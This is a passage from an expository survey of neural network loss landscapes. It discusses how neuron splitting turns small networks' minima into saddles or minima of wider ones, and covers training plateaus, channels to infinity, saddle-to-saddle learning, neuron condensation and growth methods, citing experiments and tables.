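1. For each neuron in the last hidden layer, list its outputs on the N examples. If N of these lists are linearly independent, some choice of output weights produces any desired targets exactly.
2. With the hidden layers fixed, the loss is convex in the output weights, so a path leads down from the current output weights to a global minimum.
3. If too few lists are independent, an arbitrarily small change to the parameters makes enough of them independent for many activation functions. The full proof extends the result to the rest.

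The threshold cannot be lower in general. For any N distinct one-dimensional inputs, Li, Ding and Sun constructed targets and a network with N − 1 hidden neurons whose loss has a strict bad minimum.

The theorem does not rule out flat bad minima, so training could stop on a level stretch from which a small push in the right direction would start a descent. It also does not limit how long the descent takes. The required width is sometimes realistic. Li, Ding and Sun point out that ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images, and that two well-known image classifiers have 1.3 million and 3 million neurons in their widest layers. Language models are much further from the threshold, since they train on billions or trillions of tokens and have no layer with that many neurons. A related theorem covers networks whose widest layer comes earlier, if the later layers do not widen again and their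 activation functions are monotonic.

### Growing a network by splitting neurons

If splitting a neuron opens a way down, a training program can do it on purpose when progress stops. Liu, Wu and Wang (2019), in *Splitting Steepest Descent for Growing Neural Architectures*, turned this idea into an algorithm:

1. Train a small network until it settles near a minimum.
2. For each neuron, find the smallest eigenvalue λ of its inner Hessian, which they call the splitting matrix.
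3. Pick the neurons with the most negative eigenvalues. Replace each with two equal copies, and shift their input weights by ε and −ε along the corresponding eigenvector. The loss changes by about ½λε².
4. Resume ordinary training, and repeat when it stalls again.

They proved that splitting into more copies with positive shares cannot lower the loss any faster for small shifts.

The algorithm gets stuck if every inner Hessian is positive definite, because further training then pushes the copies back together. *Steepest Neural Architecture Descent* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2020) solved this by allowing negative shares. Suppose the largest eigenvalue of a neuron's inner Hessian is 2, and its two copies have shares of −1 and 2. Shifting the first copy by ε and the second by ε/2 along the eigenvector then changes the loss by −½ε². When both positive and negative shares are allowed, some split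 of a neuron lowers the loss to second order unless its inner Hessian is zero.

Wu and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, a two-layer network grown this way from a single neuron reaches a training error of η after at most on the order of (N/dη)^(3/2) splits, where d is the number of inputs.

They tested both versions on MobileNetV1, a compact image classifier. The table gives the accuracy on ImageNet at two levels of computing cost.

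| | Standard network | Grown, positive shares | Grown, either sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.56 billion operations per image | 72.93% | 73.96% | 74.12% |
| About 0.14 billion operations per image | 65.20% | 68.26% | 68.72% |

On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the network grown with shares of either sign reached 70.19% accuracy and used 22% fewer operations than the full-size network, which reached 69.04%. Most of the improvement came from growing the network, and allowing negative shares added 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points in these tests.

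The results show that the new directions are useful, but not that wide networks are easier to train from a random start. The algorithm also determines which layers receive more neurons, and a better distribution of neurons across layers could account for much of the gain. Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Energy-Aware Neural Architecture Optimization with Fast Splitting Steepest Descent*, chose where to add neurons by weighing the expected fall in loss against the energy each new neuron would use. Their faster method for finding the eigenvalues takes about as much computation as ordinary backpropagation.

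### Other ways to add neurons

Adding a neuron with an output weight of zero and unrelated input weights often lowers the loss faster than splitting an existing neuron. The added neuron usually gives the loss a slope, and for small steps any slope lowers the loss faster than the negative curvature that splitting can create.

Some growth methods take advantage of this. *Growing Networks with Autonomous Pruning* (2026) describes GradMax, which adds neurons in a way that disturbs the existing weights as little as possible and speeds up later learning as much as possible. The same paper warns that growth methods can fill a network with redundant neurons.

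This strengthens the case that width helps training, but embedding explains less of the benefit. If a wide network reproduces a narrow network's bad minimum by setting the extra neurons' output weights to zero, training can usually reduce the loss immediately, without having to escape a saddle.

Escaping a saddle may also lead only to another saddle. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) gives an example of ordinary gradient descent in which the loss falls quickly after the escape and then flattens near a new saddle. The paper also presents a training method that starts with one neuron in each hidden layer, treats the trained result as a saddle of a larger network in which the other neurons are inactive, and then activates neurons chosen to escape that saddle.

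Researchers have also applied neuron splitting to language models. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) studies how to start training a large model from a smaller, already trained one. One of its methods, Net2Net, copies neurons and divides each one's outgoing weights equally among the copies. The experiments add a little noise so that the copies are not identical.

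Language models have many outputs, so the cross term normally gives the copies a way to separate. But the theorems about minima apply only loosely to these models, because training usually ends well before it reaches a critical point.

### Very wide networks

Existing proofs that gradient descent reaches a global minimum in very wide networks do not involve embedding. In many of these proofs, each parameter moves so little from its random starting value that the network behaves almost like a linear function of its parameters. The loss is then nearly convex along the whole training path, and gradient descent never has to escape from a narrow network's minimum. If this is why wide networks train well, we don't need the change from minima to saddles to explain it.

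The reply is that these proofs require too much width to explain the effect of a few extra neurons. Li, Ding and Sun cite a proof that needs the number of neurons to grow as the tenth power of the number of examples. Wu and colleagues cite a milder requirement, the square of the number of examples, divided by the number of inputs. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, each with 3,072 inputs, that is about 800,000 neurons, ignoring constant factors.

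Safran and colleagues add that these nearly linear methods cannot learn even a single ReLU neuron unless the number of student neurons grows exponentially with the number of inputs. These methods therefore cannot explain why students trained to imitate an 18-neuron teacher failed in 90% of runs with 18 neurons but in none with 20. Li, Ding and Sun similarly object that proving very wide networks train well does not show that they train better than narrow ones.

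The two explanations apply at different widths, and both could be correct. Many practical networks fall between those widths, with far more than one or two surplus neurons but fewer than the convergence proofs require.

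## The view that embedded points still slow or trap training

Even if extra neurons turn most bad minima into saddles, training can spend a long time near a saddle, and some embedded points remain minima. The lines of critical points created by splitting a neuron are infinite, so they run through the whole parameter space. In a network with only one extra neuron, sets of embedded critical points can outnumber the sets of global minima. The loss is also nearly flat around embedded points. It does not change along the line, and the curvature that could separate two copies of a neuron is often weak because it is proportional to the remaining error.

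Researchers suspected this long before anyone named the Embedding Principle. In the 1990s they often saw training error stall for a long time and then suddenly drop, and Fukumizu and Amari offered an explanation in 2000.

### A line that attracts in one part and releases in another

Fukumizu and Amari studied training near the region where a network computes a function that a smaller one could also compute, particularly near the lines that splitting creates.

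In a one-output network whose split neuron has a positive definite inner Hessian, the points on the line with c between 0 and 1 are minima and the others are saddles. The minima therefore attract the parameters and the saddles repel them, although the network computes the same function everywhere on the line.

Gradient flow that reaches the attracting part stays there. Training on one example at a time adds fluctuations, which move the parameters back and forth along the line until they cross c = 0 or c = 1. The copies then separate and the loss drops. Because the movement is random, the crossing can take a very long time.

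Fukumizu and Amari tested the theory in two simulations. The first used a network with one input, two hidden neurons, no biases and the logistic activation function φ. The target was 2φ(x) − φ(4x) plus a little noise. The best one-neuron fit had a positive inner Hessian, so splitting that neuron equally in two should give a minimum. They computed the loss at a million random parameter settings close to the split point, and it was always higher than at the point itself. With one input weight per neuron, part of the line of possible splits always consists of minima unless the inner Hessian is zero.

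The second simulation used three tanh neurons and two inputs. For many data sets the inner Hessian had eigenvalues of both signs, which rules out minima, but Fukumizu and Amari found some data sets for which the matrix was definite. They started training close to one of the resulting minima and presented 100 examples one at a time in a fixed cycle. The error hardly changed for about 50,000 passes through the data, then fell steeply.

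A surviving minimum can therefore cause a long plateau. But the simulation started very close to one, so it does not show how often ordinary training reaches one. Fukumizu and Amari also left open whether such points are the only cause of plateaus.

Later work in this tradition describes the same region through the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the network's output responds to changes in the parameters. For squared error, this matrix is proportional to the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian, averaged over the inputs. Where a network reduces to a smaller one, some parameter changes have no effect on the output, so the matrix has a zero eigenvalue. Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006) review the consequences and describe a strong effect on the path of training, including plateaus. In *Dynamics of learning in multilayer perceptrons near singularities*, Cousseau, Ozeki and Amari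 analyze training near these points when the target needs fewer neurons than the network has.

### Two neurons and a noisy target

Maleknia and Sato (2026) returned to the two-neuron model in *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*. They trained a₁ tanh(w₁x) + a₂ tanh(w₂x) to fit 2 tanh(x), a target that needs only one neuron. They drew 100 inputs from a normal distribution and ran two million steps of gradient descent, once with exact targets and once with added noise of standard deviation 0.2.

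Training first reached a plateau when the parameters approached the region where the network reduces to a smaller one. It slowed again when they came close to settings that compute the true function. With exact targets, the training error kept falling from there, but with noisy targets it stayed flat until the parameters moved away and settled on a function that fitted the noise. Maleknia and Sato call this sequence a "saddle-saddle-attractor scenario".

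The slowdown near the true function does not prevent good results. Training beyond that point lowers the error on the training examples by fitting their noise, so a network that stopped there would do better on new data.

Maleknia and Sato themselves prove that when the data are noisy, almost surely none of the settings that compute the true function is a critical point, so none is a saddle. The nearby critical points are probably embedded copies of the best one-neuron fit to the noisy data.

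That also casts doubt on their broader conclusion that almost every starting point leads to the best two-neuron fit. They prove, under certain conditions and with high probability, that this fit is unique up to swaps and sign flips of neurons, but not that training reaches it. Each neuron in this model has one input weight, so Fukumizu and Amari's theorem applies. It shows that, unless the inner Hessian is zero, part of the line from the best one-neuron fit consists of minima that attract a region of starting points with nonzero volume. That region may be small, since all the trajectories in the 2026 experiments reached the same solution.

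### Why some data sets produce plateaus

Plateaus seldom appear in modern practice, though they should appear in nearly all training runs if they come from the structure of the network. Yoshida and Okada (2020), in *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network*, looked for the reason in the data. In their experiments, small ReLU networks had clear plateaus when trained on Iris but not on MNIST.

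Those two networks also differed in size and number of outputs. To isolate the effect of the inputs, Yoshida and Okada trained the same kind of student network, with two hidden neurons and one output, to imitate a teacher on inputs from Iris, MNIST or a normal distribution. The loss curves still looked very different.

They then analyzed the problem in the limit of many inputs, with two student neurons, two teacher neurons and all output weights fixed at 1. While the student neurons are alike, the student can compute no more than a single neuron with an output weight of 2. The plateau lasts until the student neurons become different.

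In this limit, the inputs affect training only through the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix, which are the variances of the inputs along perpendicular directions. Two properties of these eigenvalues matter:

- **Their average size.** Smaller inputs make the plateau longer but also lower, so it is harder to see. In a network without an activation function, reducing the average eigenvalue tenfold makes training ten times slower. Here the plateau lengthens by more than that.
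- **Their spread.** When Yoshida and Okada kept the average at 1 and moved two groups of eigenvalues further apart, the plateau became shorter.

The average eigenvalue is about 15.9 for Iris and 0.112 for MNIST, which fits the visible plateaus on Iris. A smooth loss curve on MNIST therefore does not rule out a plateau. Yoshida and Okada suggest that training on MNIST may be on a very long plateau where the loss is so low that nobody notices it.

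The analysis covers only networks with two hidden neurons and one output. Yoshida and Okada cite earlier findings that having several outputs makes plateaus milder and that shortcut connections between layers remove some of the singular points. The effect of having several outputs agrees with the theory of splitting because of the cross term. Most modern networks have many outputs, and many have shortcut connections.

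### How often training ends with duplicated neurons

Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues measured how often training from an ordinary random start ends at a surviving embedded minimum in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025). They trained one-output networks with 1 to 5 hidden neurons to fit a bumpy function of two variables. The number of starts ranged from 100 for the smallest network to 1,600 for the largest. They followed gradient flow with a numerical solver until the gradient was extremely small.

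Without biases, between 10% and 30% of training runs ended at minima with duplicated neurons. Networks of different widths stopped at identical losses because they computed identical functions. Martinelli and colleagues took a minimum of a two-neuron network, split one of its neurons and moved the parameters slightly off the line. The network returned to the line when the share was between 0 and 1, and otherwise moved away and reached a different minimum.

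Adding biases removed almost all of these minima. A bias acts as one more input weight, so the inner Hessian has three eigenvalues instead of two, and all three must have the same sign for any part of the line to be a minimum. This makes minima less likely, though Martinelli and colleagues note that the signs are hard to predict in general.

This result considerably weakens the case that embedded minima trap training. The simulations by Fukumizu and Amari and by Maleknia and Sato also left out biases, which most practical networks have. In a larger set of 4,420 networks, all with biases, Martinelli and colleagues found almost no exact duplicates. They conclude that the embedded lines themselves do not seem to cause problems in realistic settings but may affect the regions around them.

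### Channels beside the embedded lines

To find out where training goes after it leaves an embedded saddle, Martinelli and colleagues trained a network with four inputs and three hidden neurons to a minimum, split one neuron with c = 1.5, and moved the parameters by 10⁻⁵ both ways along the line of most negative curvature. In one direction, gradient flow led to an ordinary minimum. In the other, the output weights of two neurons kept growing, one positive and one negative, while their input weights became more and more alike. The loss kept falling, but extremely slowly.

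They call such a path a channel to infinity. Far along it, the movement is almost entirely one output weight rising while the other falls. A line created by splitting runs in the same direction, so the channel becomes parallel to it.

They do not become close, however. Many other parameters change on the way from the saddle to the channel, including the input weights that the two neurons eventually share. Martinelli and colleagues found it difficult to trace a channel back to its embedded line. Merging the two neurons and retraining the smaller network sometimes led to a different channel, and one channel can have several parallel lines.

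### From two neurons to a gated linear unit

Two neurons with equal input weights can do no more than one, but two neurons with nearly equal input weights and very large, opposite output weights can compute something new. To see this, write the two neurons' weights as

w₁ = w + εu and w₂ = w − εu,

a₁ = A/2 + B/(2ε) and a₂ = A/2 − B/(2ε).

Here w is the average of the input weights, u is a direction of length one, and ε is half the distance between the two sets of input weights. A is the sum of the output weights, and B/ε is the gap between them. The contribution of the two neurons is then

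(A/2) · [σ(w₁·x) + σ(w₂·x)] + B · [σ(w₁·x) − σ(w₂·x)] / (2ε).

1. As ε shrinks, both terms in the first bracket approach σ(w·x), so the first part becomes Aσ(w·x).
2. The second bracket, divided by 2ε, is the change in σ between two nearby points divided by the distance between them. It approaches the slope of σ in the direction u, which is (u·x)σ′(w·x).

The limit is

Aσ(w·x) + B(u·x)σ′(w·x).

The first term is an ordinary neuron. The second is a gated linear unit, a linear function of the input multiplied by a gate that controls how much of it passes through. If σ is softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, the gate is the logistic function, whose values lie between 0 and 1.

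For example, take two tanh neurons with A = 2, B = 1, an average input weight of 0.5 and a single input x = 1:

| ε | Input weights | Output weights | Combined output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 6 and −4 | 1.7025 |
| 0.01 | 0.51 and 0.49 | 51 and −49 | 1.7106 |
| Limit | both 0.5 | infinite, with opposite signs | 1.7107 |

A single tanh neuron with an input weight of 0.5 and an output weight of 2 would give 0.924. The gated unit accounts for the difference of 0.786. Most of the benefit is already present at ε = 0.1, so a network gains the new ability near the entrance of the channel.

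The narrower network therefore generally cannot compute the function at the end of a channel. A channel lies near embedded points but does not consist of them, and the Embedding Principle does not imply that it exists.

Channels can also involve more than two neurons. With three, the limit can include the second derivative of the activation function, and some output weights then grow as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

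### Flatter along the channel, steeper across it

In the formula for two neurons, the error terms proportional to ε cancel, which leaves an error of order ε². Near the end of a channel the loss is therefore approximately L∞ + qε², where L∞ is the loss in the limit and q is a constant. If q is positive, the loss keeps falling as ε shrinks.

Let D = B/ε be the gap between the output weights. The loss is L∞ + qB²/D², and its slope along the channel is −2qB²/D³. If the gap grows tenfold, the slope becomes a thousand times smaller. Under gradient flow, D grows only as the fourth root of time, so a gap ten times as wide takes about 10,000 times as long to reach. Martinelli and colleagues never got 1/ε above a few hundred with the solver alone, even in small networks.

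The loss curves more sharply across the channel even as the path along the channel becomes flatter. Changing one neuron's input weights changes the network's output in proportion to that neuron's output weight, so the curvature in that direction grows with the square of the output weight. The largest Hessian eigenvalue therefore rises as 1/ε².

Gradient descent with step size η is stable only while the largest eigenvalue stays below 2/η, so the smallest ε it can reach is proportional to √η. A step size 100 times smaller therefore lets the gap between the output weights grow only ten times wider. In a small example, stochastic gradient descent and Adam both found the entrance to a channel easily and stopped soon afterwards. The point where they stopped looks like an ordinary flat minimum with finite weights, so researchers can easily overlook the channel.

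Martinelli and colleagues tested whether channels continue to infinity in a network with 81 parameters, but they have not proved it in general. They repeatedly halved ε and let gradient flow readjust the parameters after each jump. The loss kept falling, A and B settled to constant values, and the error and the curvature changed with ε as predicted. In *SAD Neural Networks*, Kranz, Gallon and colleagues (2025) prove that, for common smooth activation functions, gradient flow either converges to a critical point or goes to infinity while the loss approaches a fixed value. Their theorem allows for minima at infinity but does not show how often training heads for one.

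### How often training enters a channel

To measure this, Martinelli and colleagues trained their 4,420 networks from standard random starts. Most had one hidden layer of 2 to 16 neurons and between 2 and 16 inputs, and some had two or three hidden layers of four neurons each. They counted a network as being in a channel if it met three criteria:

- The norm of its parameters exceeded 1,000.
- At least two neurons had input weights pointing in almost the same direction, with a cosine distance below 0.001. Cosine distance is 0 for vectors with the same direction and 1 for vectors at right angles.
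- More than 90% of each late update, measured by its length, lay in the directions that belong to the channel.

For the networks with several hidden layers, they used only the first two criteria to locate channels.

The targets were the bumpy function from the earlier experiment, extended to more inputs, and four families of random functions that ranged from smooth to rough. Martinelli and colleagues report a substantial probability of entering a channel on all five data sets. Among the random functions, the probability rose with roughness. This is consistent with the gated-unit limit, since a network fitting a rough target gains more from using the derivative of its activation function as well as the function itself. In networks with three hidden layers, channels appeared in every layer and sometimes in several at once.

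The count could be too low, because the output weights grow so slowly that a network that has just entered a channel may not reach the required norm of 1,000 before the run ends. The count also doesn't show whether these networks passed near an embedded saddle on the way, because they started from random settings rather than from split neurons.

ReLU networks are harder to assess. On a finite data set, kinks in the activation function create creases in the loss where gradient flow can stop. Martinelli and colleagues give an example of a channel for a ReLU network with unlimited data, but they measured frequency only for smooth activation functions.

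### How serious an obstacle the channels are

The losses of networks in channels were distributed much like those of networks at ordinary minima, so on these problems stopping in a channel is no worse than stopping at an ordinary minimum. Both could still be far from the best possible loss, because small networks also have many bad minima.

Martinelli and colleagues found a case in which the lowest loss lies at the infinite end of a channel. They fitted a step-like curve with a wiggle in the middle, using two neurons with an S-shaped activation function and no biases. This problem has three kinds of stable solution: a surviving embedded minimum, a poor channel and a good channel that leads to the lowest loss. Gradient flow along the good channel never reaches the end, but most of the reduction in loss comes early. They therefore count channels among the reasons that small networks train as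 well as they do.

Training can also get stuck without any duplicated neurons, so a narrow network getting stuck is not evidence that an embedded point stopped it. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, studied the same teacher–student problem as Safran and Shamir. For a teacher of 17 neurons, they trained students of 17, 18 and 19 neurons from 10,000 starts each. Students with 17 neurons often stopped at one of a few distinct losses. At each of these losses, a certain number of student neurons pointed away from the teacher neurons they should have matched, and the others had adjusted to compensate. Some of these minima remained with 18 neurons, and almost none did with 19.

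Weight decay should shorten the channels, because it penalizes the large output weights they require. For a penalty of μ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, the gap D adds about μD²/4 to the loss. If the other quantities stay fixed, the penalized loss is lowest where D⁴ = 4qB²/μ. With qB² = 1 and μ = 10⁻⁴, the gap would stop growing at about 14. Martinelli and colleagues similarly expect a penalty to halt training partway along a channel and leave the network with an approximate gated unit. They have not tested this, and their runs included a penalty only when the parameter norm exceeded 1,000, to stop its growth.

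Martinelli and colleagues also have not tested large models. Their largest one-layer network has 289 parameters, and following gradient flow accurately takes much more computation as networks grow. They expect channels in the fully connected layers of language models and in image classifiers, but they describe this as speculation without evidence from simulations. They note that other researchers have found groups of similar neurons in large image classifiers. But similar input weights alone do not establish a channel, because the output weights must also be growing in opposite directions.

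## The view that embedded points lead training through simple functions first

A wide network that starts training with very small weights outputs almost zero for every input, as a network with no hidden neurons would. On this view, training then brings it close to the best function that one neuron can compute, where it stalls near an embedded saddle. After escaping, it approaches a function that needs two neurons, and so on until it fits the data. The embedded saddles would set the order of learning, with simple functions first. Training would end at the first function that fits, which may need only a few neurons. This could explain why networks with far more parameters than examples often do well on new data.

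### Wide networks that stall at a small network's solution

Zhang and colleagues observed such a sequence in their 2021 paper. They trained a tanh network with 500 hidden neurons to fit 50 points on a curve, starting from small weights. When the loss almost stopped falling at one stage, the network's output was very close to the best fit of a one-neuron network, and by the end it was close to the best fit of a three-neuron network. The large network did not overfit, although it had at least 20 times as many parameters as data points.

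The search at widths 1 to 3 on the same data found four critical points, which give the losses and output functions at which training could stall. In the three-neuron network, the Hessian has two zero eigenvalues at the point embedded from width 1, one at each of the two points from width 2, and none at the point that exists only at width 3, so the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of added neurons. The loss landscape of the 500-neuron network contains copies of all four points, and training appears to have stalled at the simplest and finished at the most complex.

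A match between outputs is weaker evidence than a match between weights, because different weights can produce nearly the same curve. Zhang and colleagues themselves write that the stall was "presumably" close to a saddle. Their experiment on MNIST looked at the weights as well:

1. They trained a ReLU network with 400 hidden neurons on 1,000 images, again from small weights, and picked a moment when the loss was falling very slowly.
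2. They removed the neurons with very small weights and grouped the others by the direction of their input weights. Within a group, the cosine of the angle between two neurons was at least 0.9.
3. This gave 58 groups. They replaced each group with one of its neurons and adjusted that neuron's output weight to stand in for the whole group.
4. They trained the resulting 58-neuron network. After a few steps it stalled at the same loss as the original.

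On 10,000 test images, the two networks made the same prediction about 98.5% of the time. The equal loss is stronger evidence, since any two fairly accurate networks agree on most digits. The grouping was loose, because a cosine of 0.9 allows an angle of about 26 degrees. The merged network needed some training before it matched the original, so the original was at best near an embedded point.

To look for stalls in training, Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*, trained two-layer ReLU networks of different widths on a one-dimensional problem. They trained each width 50 times, for 100,000 passes through the data, and measured how long the loss stayed near each value. Training stalled at similar losses across widths. The wider networks spent more of their time at the lower losses, which suggests that they escaped from saddles more easily.

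### Settings that keep a wide network narrow

These experiments do not explain why training should go from one embedded point to another that is only slightly more complex. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, propose a mechanism. Their theory covers any layer that adds up the contributions of interchangeable units:

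Σ φ(z; u_i) v_i.

Here z is the layer's input, and u_i and v_i are the input and output weights of unit i. A unit can be a hidden neuron, a convolutional kernel (a small filter in an image network) or an attention head (the part of a transformer that weighs other tokens when processing each token).

Splitting a unit works for every activation function φ, but some architectures allow other ways to add a unit while keeping the gradient at zero. If a unit with zero weights outputs zero, the network can have a spare unit whose weights are all zero. In a ReLU network, the copy's input weights can be any positive multiple of the original's. In a linear network, the new unit's weights can be a mixture of all the existing units' weights. The saddles that Zhang, Saxe and Latham's networks visited came from these additional constructions, not from ordinary splitting.

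Gradient flow keeps identical units identical, as the symmetry argument showed. It also keeps a spare unit at zero and keeps the weights of two ReLU neurons proportional if they start that way. Each of these conditions defines an invariant set, which is a set of parameter settings that gradient flow never leaves. On each of these sets, the network can compute only what a narrower network could. Every additional condition, such as a second pair of identical units, lowers the effective width by one.

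Relaxing one condition at a saddle with effective width h, for example by giving one spare unit small non-zero weights, puts the network on an invariant set with effective width h + 1. If training then converges, it must converge to a critical point of that effective width. When h + 1 units cannot fit the data, that point is usually another saddle of the full network, and the process can repeat from there.

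Such paths exist for fully connected, convolutional and attention layers, and in deep networks. But randomly chosen weights almost never lie exactly on an invariant set. Ordinary training stays close to one only if a few weights grow much faster than all the others.

### Why some weights grow first

In a linear network, the data create this difference in speed. Near zero, the weights grow exponentially along certain directions, at rates equal to the singular values of the correlation matrix between inputs and targets. A large singular value means a strong relationship. Suppose that the two largest are 1 and 0.5, and that the weights start at 0.001 along both directions. When the weights along the stronger direction reach 1, those along the weaker one have only reached about 0.03, so the network is close to having a single effective neuron. If the second singular value is 0.9 instead, the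 weights along the weaker direction have reached 0.5 by then, and the stages overlap.

In networks whose units depend on the square of their input weights, differences in the initial weights make some units grow much sooner than others. The simplest example is dv/dt = v², where v is a unit's size, so larger units grow faster. If two units start at 0.002 and 0.001, the first reaches 1 after 499 units of time, when the second has only doubled to 0.002. Linear self-attention, a simplified attention layer without the softmax function, behaves this way, so its heads grow one after another.

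After the first stage, the network is near a new saddle, and the same calculation applies to the weights that are still small. According to Zhang, Saxe and Latham, mathematicians have proved the whole sequence of saddles only for diagonal linear networks, where each input has its own separate chain of weights, and only in the limit of very small initial weights. For ordinary linear networks, they understand the approach to the first saddle well but not, in general, the approach to later ones.

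### What counts as simple, and how long each stage lasts

The theory defines a simple function as one that the architecture can express with few units, so the meaning depends on the architecture.

| Architecture | Unit | A simpler function has |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, fully connected | Neuron | Lower rank: it uses fewer independent combinations of the inputs |
| ReLU, fully connected | Neuron | Fewer kinks |
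| Convolutional | Kernel | Fewer kernels |
| Self-attention | Head | Fewer heads |

Zhang, Saxe and Latham simulated six architectures, including linear, ReLU, convolutional and linear attention networks. Each stalled at a function that needs one unit and finished at a function that needs two.

Further simulations tested what shortens the plateaus. The data had three important directions, whose strengths followed a power law.

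| Change | Linear network | Linear self-attention |
|---|---|---|
| More units | Little effect | Shorter plateaus |
| Strengths of the directions more alike | Shorter plateaus | Shorter plateaus |
| Strengths all equal | Only the first plateau remains | Plateaus shorten but remain |

These results match the two mechanisms. Adding neurons to a linear network does not change the strengths of the directions in the data. Adding attention heads gives more random starting values, so the largest ones lie closer together and the next head follows soon after the previous one.

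Increasing the size of the random initial weights also shortens the plateaus, until the stages disappear. But training can go through stages without small initial weights. When Zhang, Saxe and Latham started linear networks from large weights close to an invariant set, the loss fell quickly at first and then went through plateaus and drops. The stages depend on how close the weights start to the invariant sets, and small weights are a simple way to start near them.

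The same stages appeared on real images. Linear and ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden neurons learned to tell two MNIST digits apart, starting from weights of about one millionth. The loss dropped twice, and one singular value of the first layer's weights grew with each drop, while the third largest stayed near zero. The length of the second plateau depends on a growth rate, which in the linear network is 3.90 for the digits 0 and 1 but 1.38 for 3 and 5, which look more alike. The second plateau should therefore last almost three times as long for 3 and 5, and the measured lengths roughly agreed with such predictions.

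Deeper networks also learned in stages in the simulations, although the analysis of growth rates covers only two-layer networks. A four-layer network learned faster with a shortcut around one or two layers, because the bypassed layers could stay near zero while the others learned.

### The trouble with tanh

The theory fits ReLU networks better than the tanh networks used in the original experiments. Near zero, tanh is almost a straight line, so the neurons of a tanh network first line up along one direction, as in a linear network, but with weights of different lengths. ReLU neurons that point the same way can merge into one whatever the lengths of their weights, but tanh neurons also need weights of equal length, because tanh(2z) is not 2 tanh(z). Lining up therefore does not bring a tanh network near an invariant set, and nothing guides it to the one-neuron saddle. Zhang, Saxe and Latham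 conclude that tanh networks probably do not move from saddle to saddle in general.

That conclusion seems to conflict with the 500-neuron tanh network that stalled at a one-neuron function. The two results can both be right if the wide network computed almost the same function as one neuron while its weights were some distance from an embedded point. Zhang, Saxe and Latham did see clear stages with the activation function z·tanh(z), which is close to z² near zero.

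### How small neurons find a direction

Kumar and Haupt study what happens at a saddle in more detail in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*. They consider saddles of ReLU and similar networks where some neurons have zero incoming and outgoing weights. To see what happens when these weights are small instead of zero, let r_k be the part of target k that the network does not yet fit, and h(x_k) the small neurons' contribution to the output. For half the sum of squared errors,

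loss ≈ loss at the saddle − Σ r_k h(x_k).

The loss falls fastest if the new contribution correlates with the part of the target that the network doesn't yet fit. Kumar and Haupt prove that gradient flow starting close enough to the saddle stays nearby long enough for the directions of the small weights to settle while their lengths remain small. Each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights also settle at proportional lengths, so if one set is zero, the other is too.

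Only some of the small neurons then grow as the network leaves the saddle. In Kumar and Haupt's experiments, the neurons that had shrunk to zero stayed there until training reached the next saddle, which again had a group of inactive neurons. Kumar and Haupt have not proved this, and they describe saddle-to-saddle learning throughout the training of deeper networks as an open problem.

Their experiments with neuron pursuit, the growth method described earlier, show that a network can learn by moving from saddle to saddle. But neuron pursuit is designed to grow a network neuron by neuron, so these experiments cannot show that ordinary training does the same.

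### Neurons that gather into groups

Xu and colleagues describe a related pattern called condensation, in which neurons in the same layer form groups with similar outputs. In one example, they trained a ReLU network with 100 hidden neurons on a curve with four kinks, starting from weights of about 0.0001. The active neurons aligned along a few directions, and the number of directions grew as training continued.

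All neurons in a layer follow the same equation of motion, so if that equation has only a few stable directions, many neurons must end up sharing them. The activation function affects how many stable directions there are early in training. Experiments suggest there are at most 2p, where p is the order of the activation function's first non-zero derivative at zero. Tanh (p = 1) gave one pair of opposite directions, and z·tanh(z) (p = 2) gave two pairs.

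A condensed network with zero gradient is at or near an embedded point, but a network can also be condensed when its gradient is not zero. Neurons with similar directions also don't always compute a simple function. In the channels to infinity described earlier, two neurons become almost identical but together compute something that one neuron cannot.

The clearest examples depend on small initial weights. Xu and colleagues summarise this with a phase diagram for very wide two-layer ReLU networks. If the initial weights of both layers have a standard deviation of m^(−γ), where m is the number of hidden neurons, then for γ above ½ the input weights change greatly relative to their initial size, and neurons condense. For γ below ½ the input weights hardly change, as in the nearly linear networks described earlier. Common software defaults use an exponent of ½, so they are on the edge of the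 region where neurons condense, or outside it.

One reply to this objection is that dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, produced condensation in tanh networks with 1,000 neurons per hidden layer and initial weights of normal size. These networks reached a low loss sooner than those with small initial weights. Xu and colleagues suggest that dropout favours neurons that do the same work because the neurons left on at each step must replace the ones switched off. Another reply is that they also found groups of similar filters in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, though the first layer showed much less grouping.

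### Pruning and distillation

Merging condensed neurons gives a smaller network that needs less computation to run, as in the reduction from 400 neurons to 58. Xu and colleagues warn that merging can harm performance when the neurons are only loosely grouped, but note that further training can repair some of the damage. Chen and Xu have applied the method to networks that model combustion.

In *SPRKD*, Dewan, Yogeswaran and Fedoruk (2026) use the Embedding Principle for distillation, which trains a small "student" network with the help of a larger "teacher". They record the weights at saddles that the teacher passes, average them, resize the result to fit the student and pull the student towards it. The student then trains on the real labels, with extra steps along directions of negative curvature and added noise when it stalls. The table gives the results for detecting malaria in images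 of blood cells.

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, after two passes through the data | 25,546 | 70.13% |
| Student that copies the teacher's outputs | 6,430 | 70.10% |
| Student trained from scratch | 6,430 | 94.47% |
| Student guided by the teacher's saddles | 6,430 | 94.80% |

The guided student was not significantly better than the student trained from scratch in a statistical test. It did far better than the student that copied the teacher, but that student imitated a poorly trained network, while the guided student learned from the true labels. The guided student's Hessian eigenvalues summed to about 33, against 71 for the student trained from scratch, so it may have ended at a flatter point. The extra steps and noise could also explain this difference.

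The method also assumes the converse of the Embedding Principle, which is false because a wide network can have saddles that come from no narrower network. Cropping and resizing a teacher's weights also differs from merging duplicated neurons.

### Functions that are simple to state and hard to find

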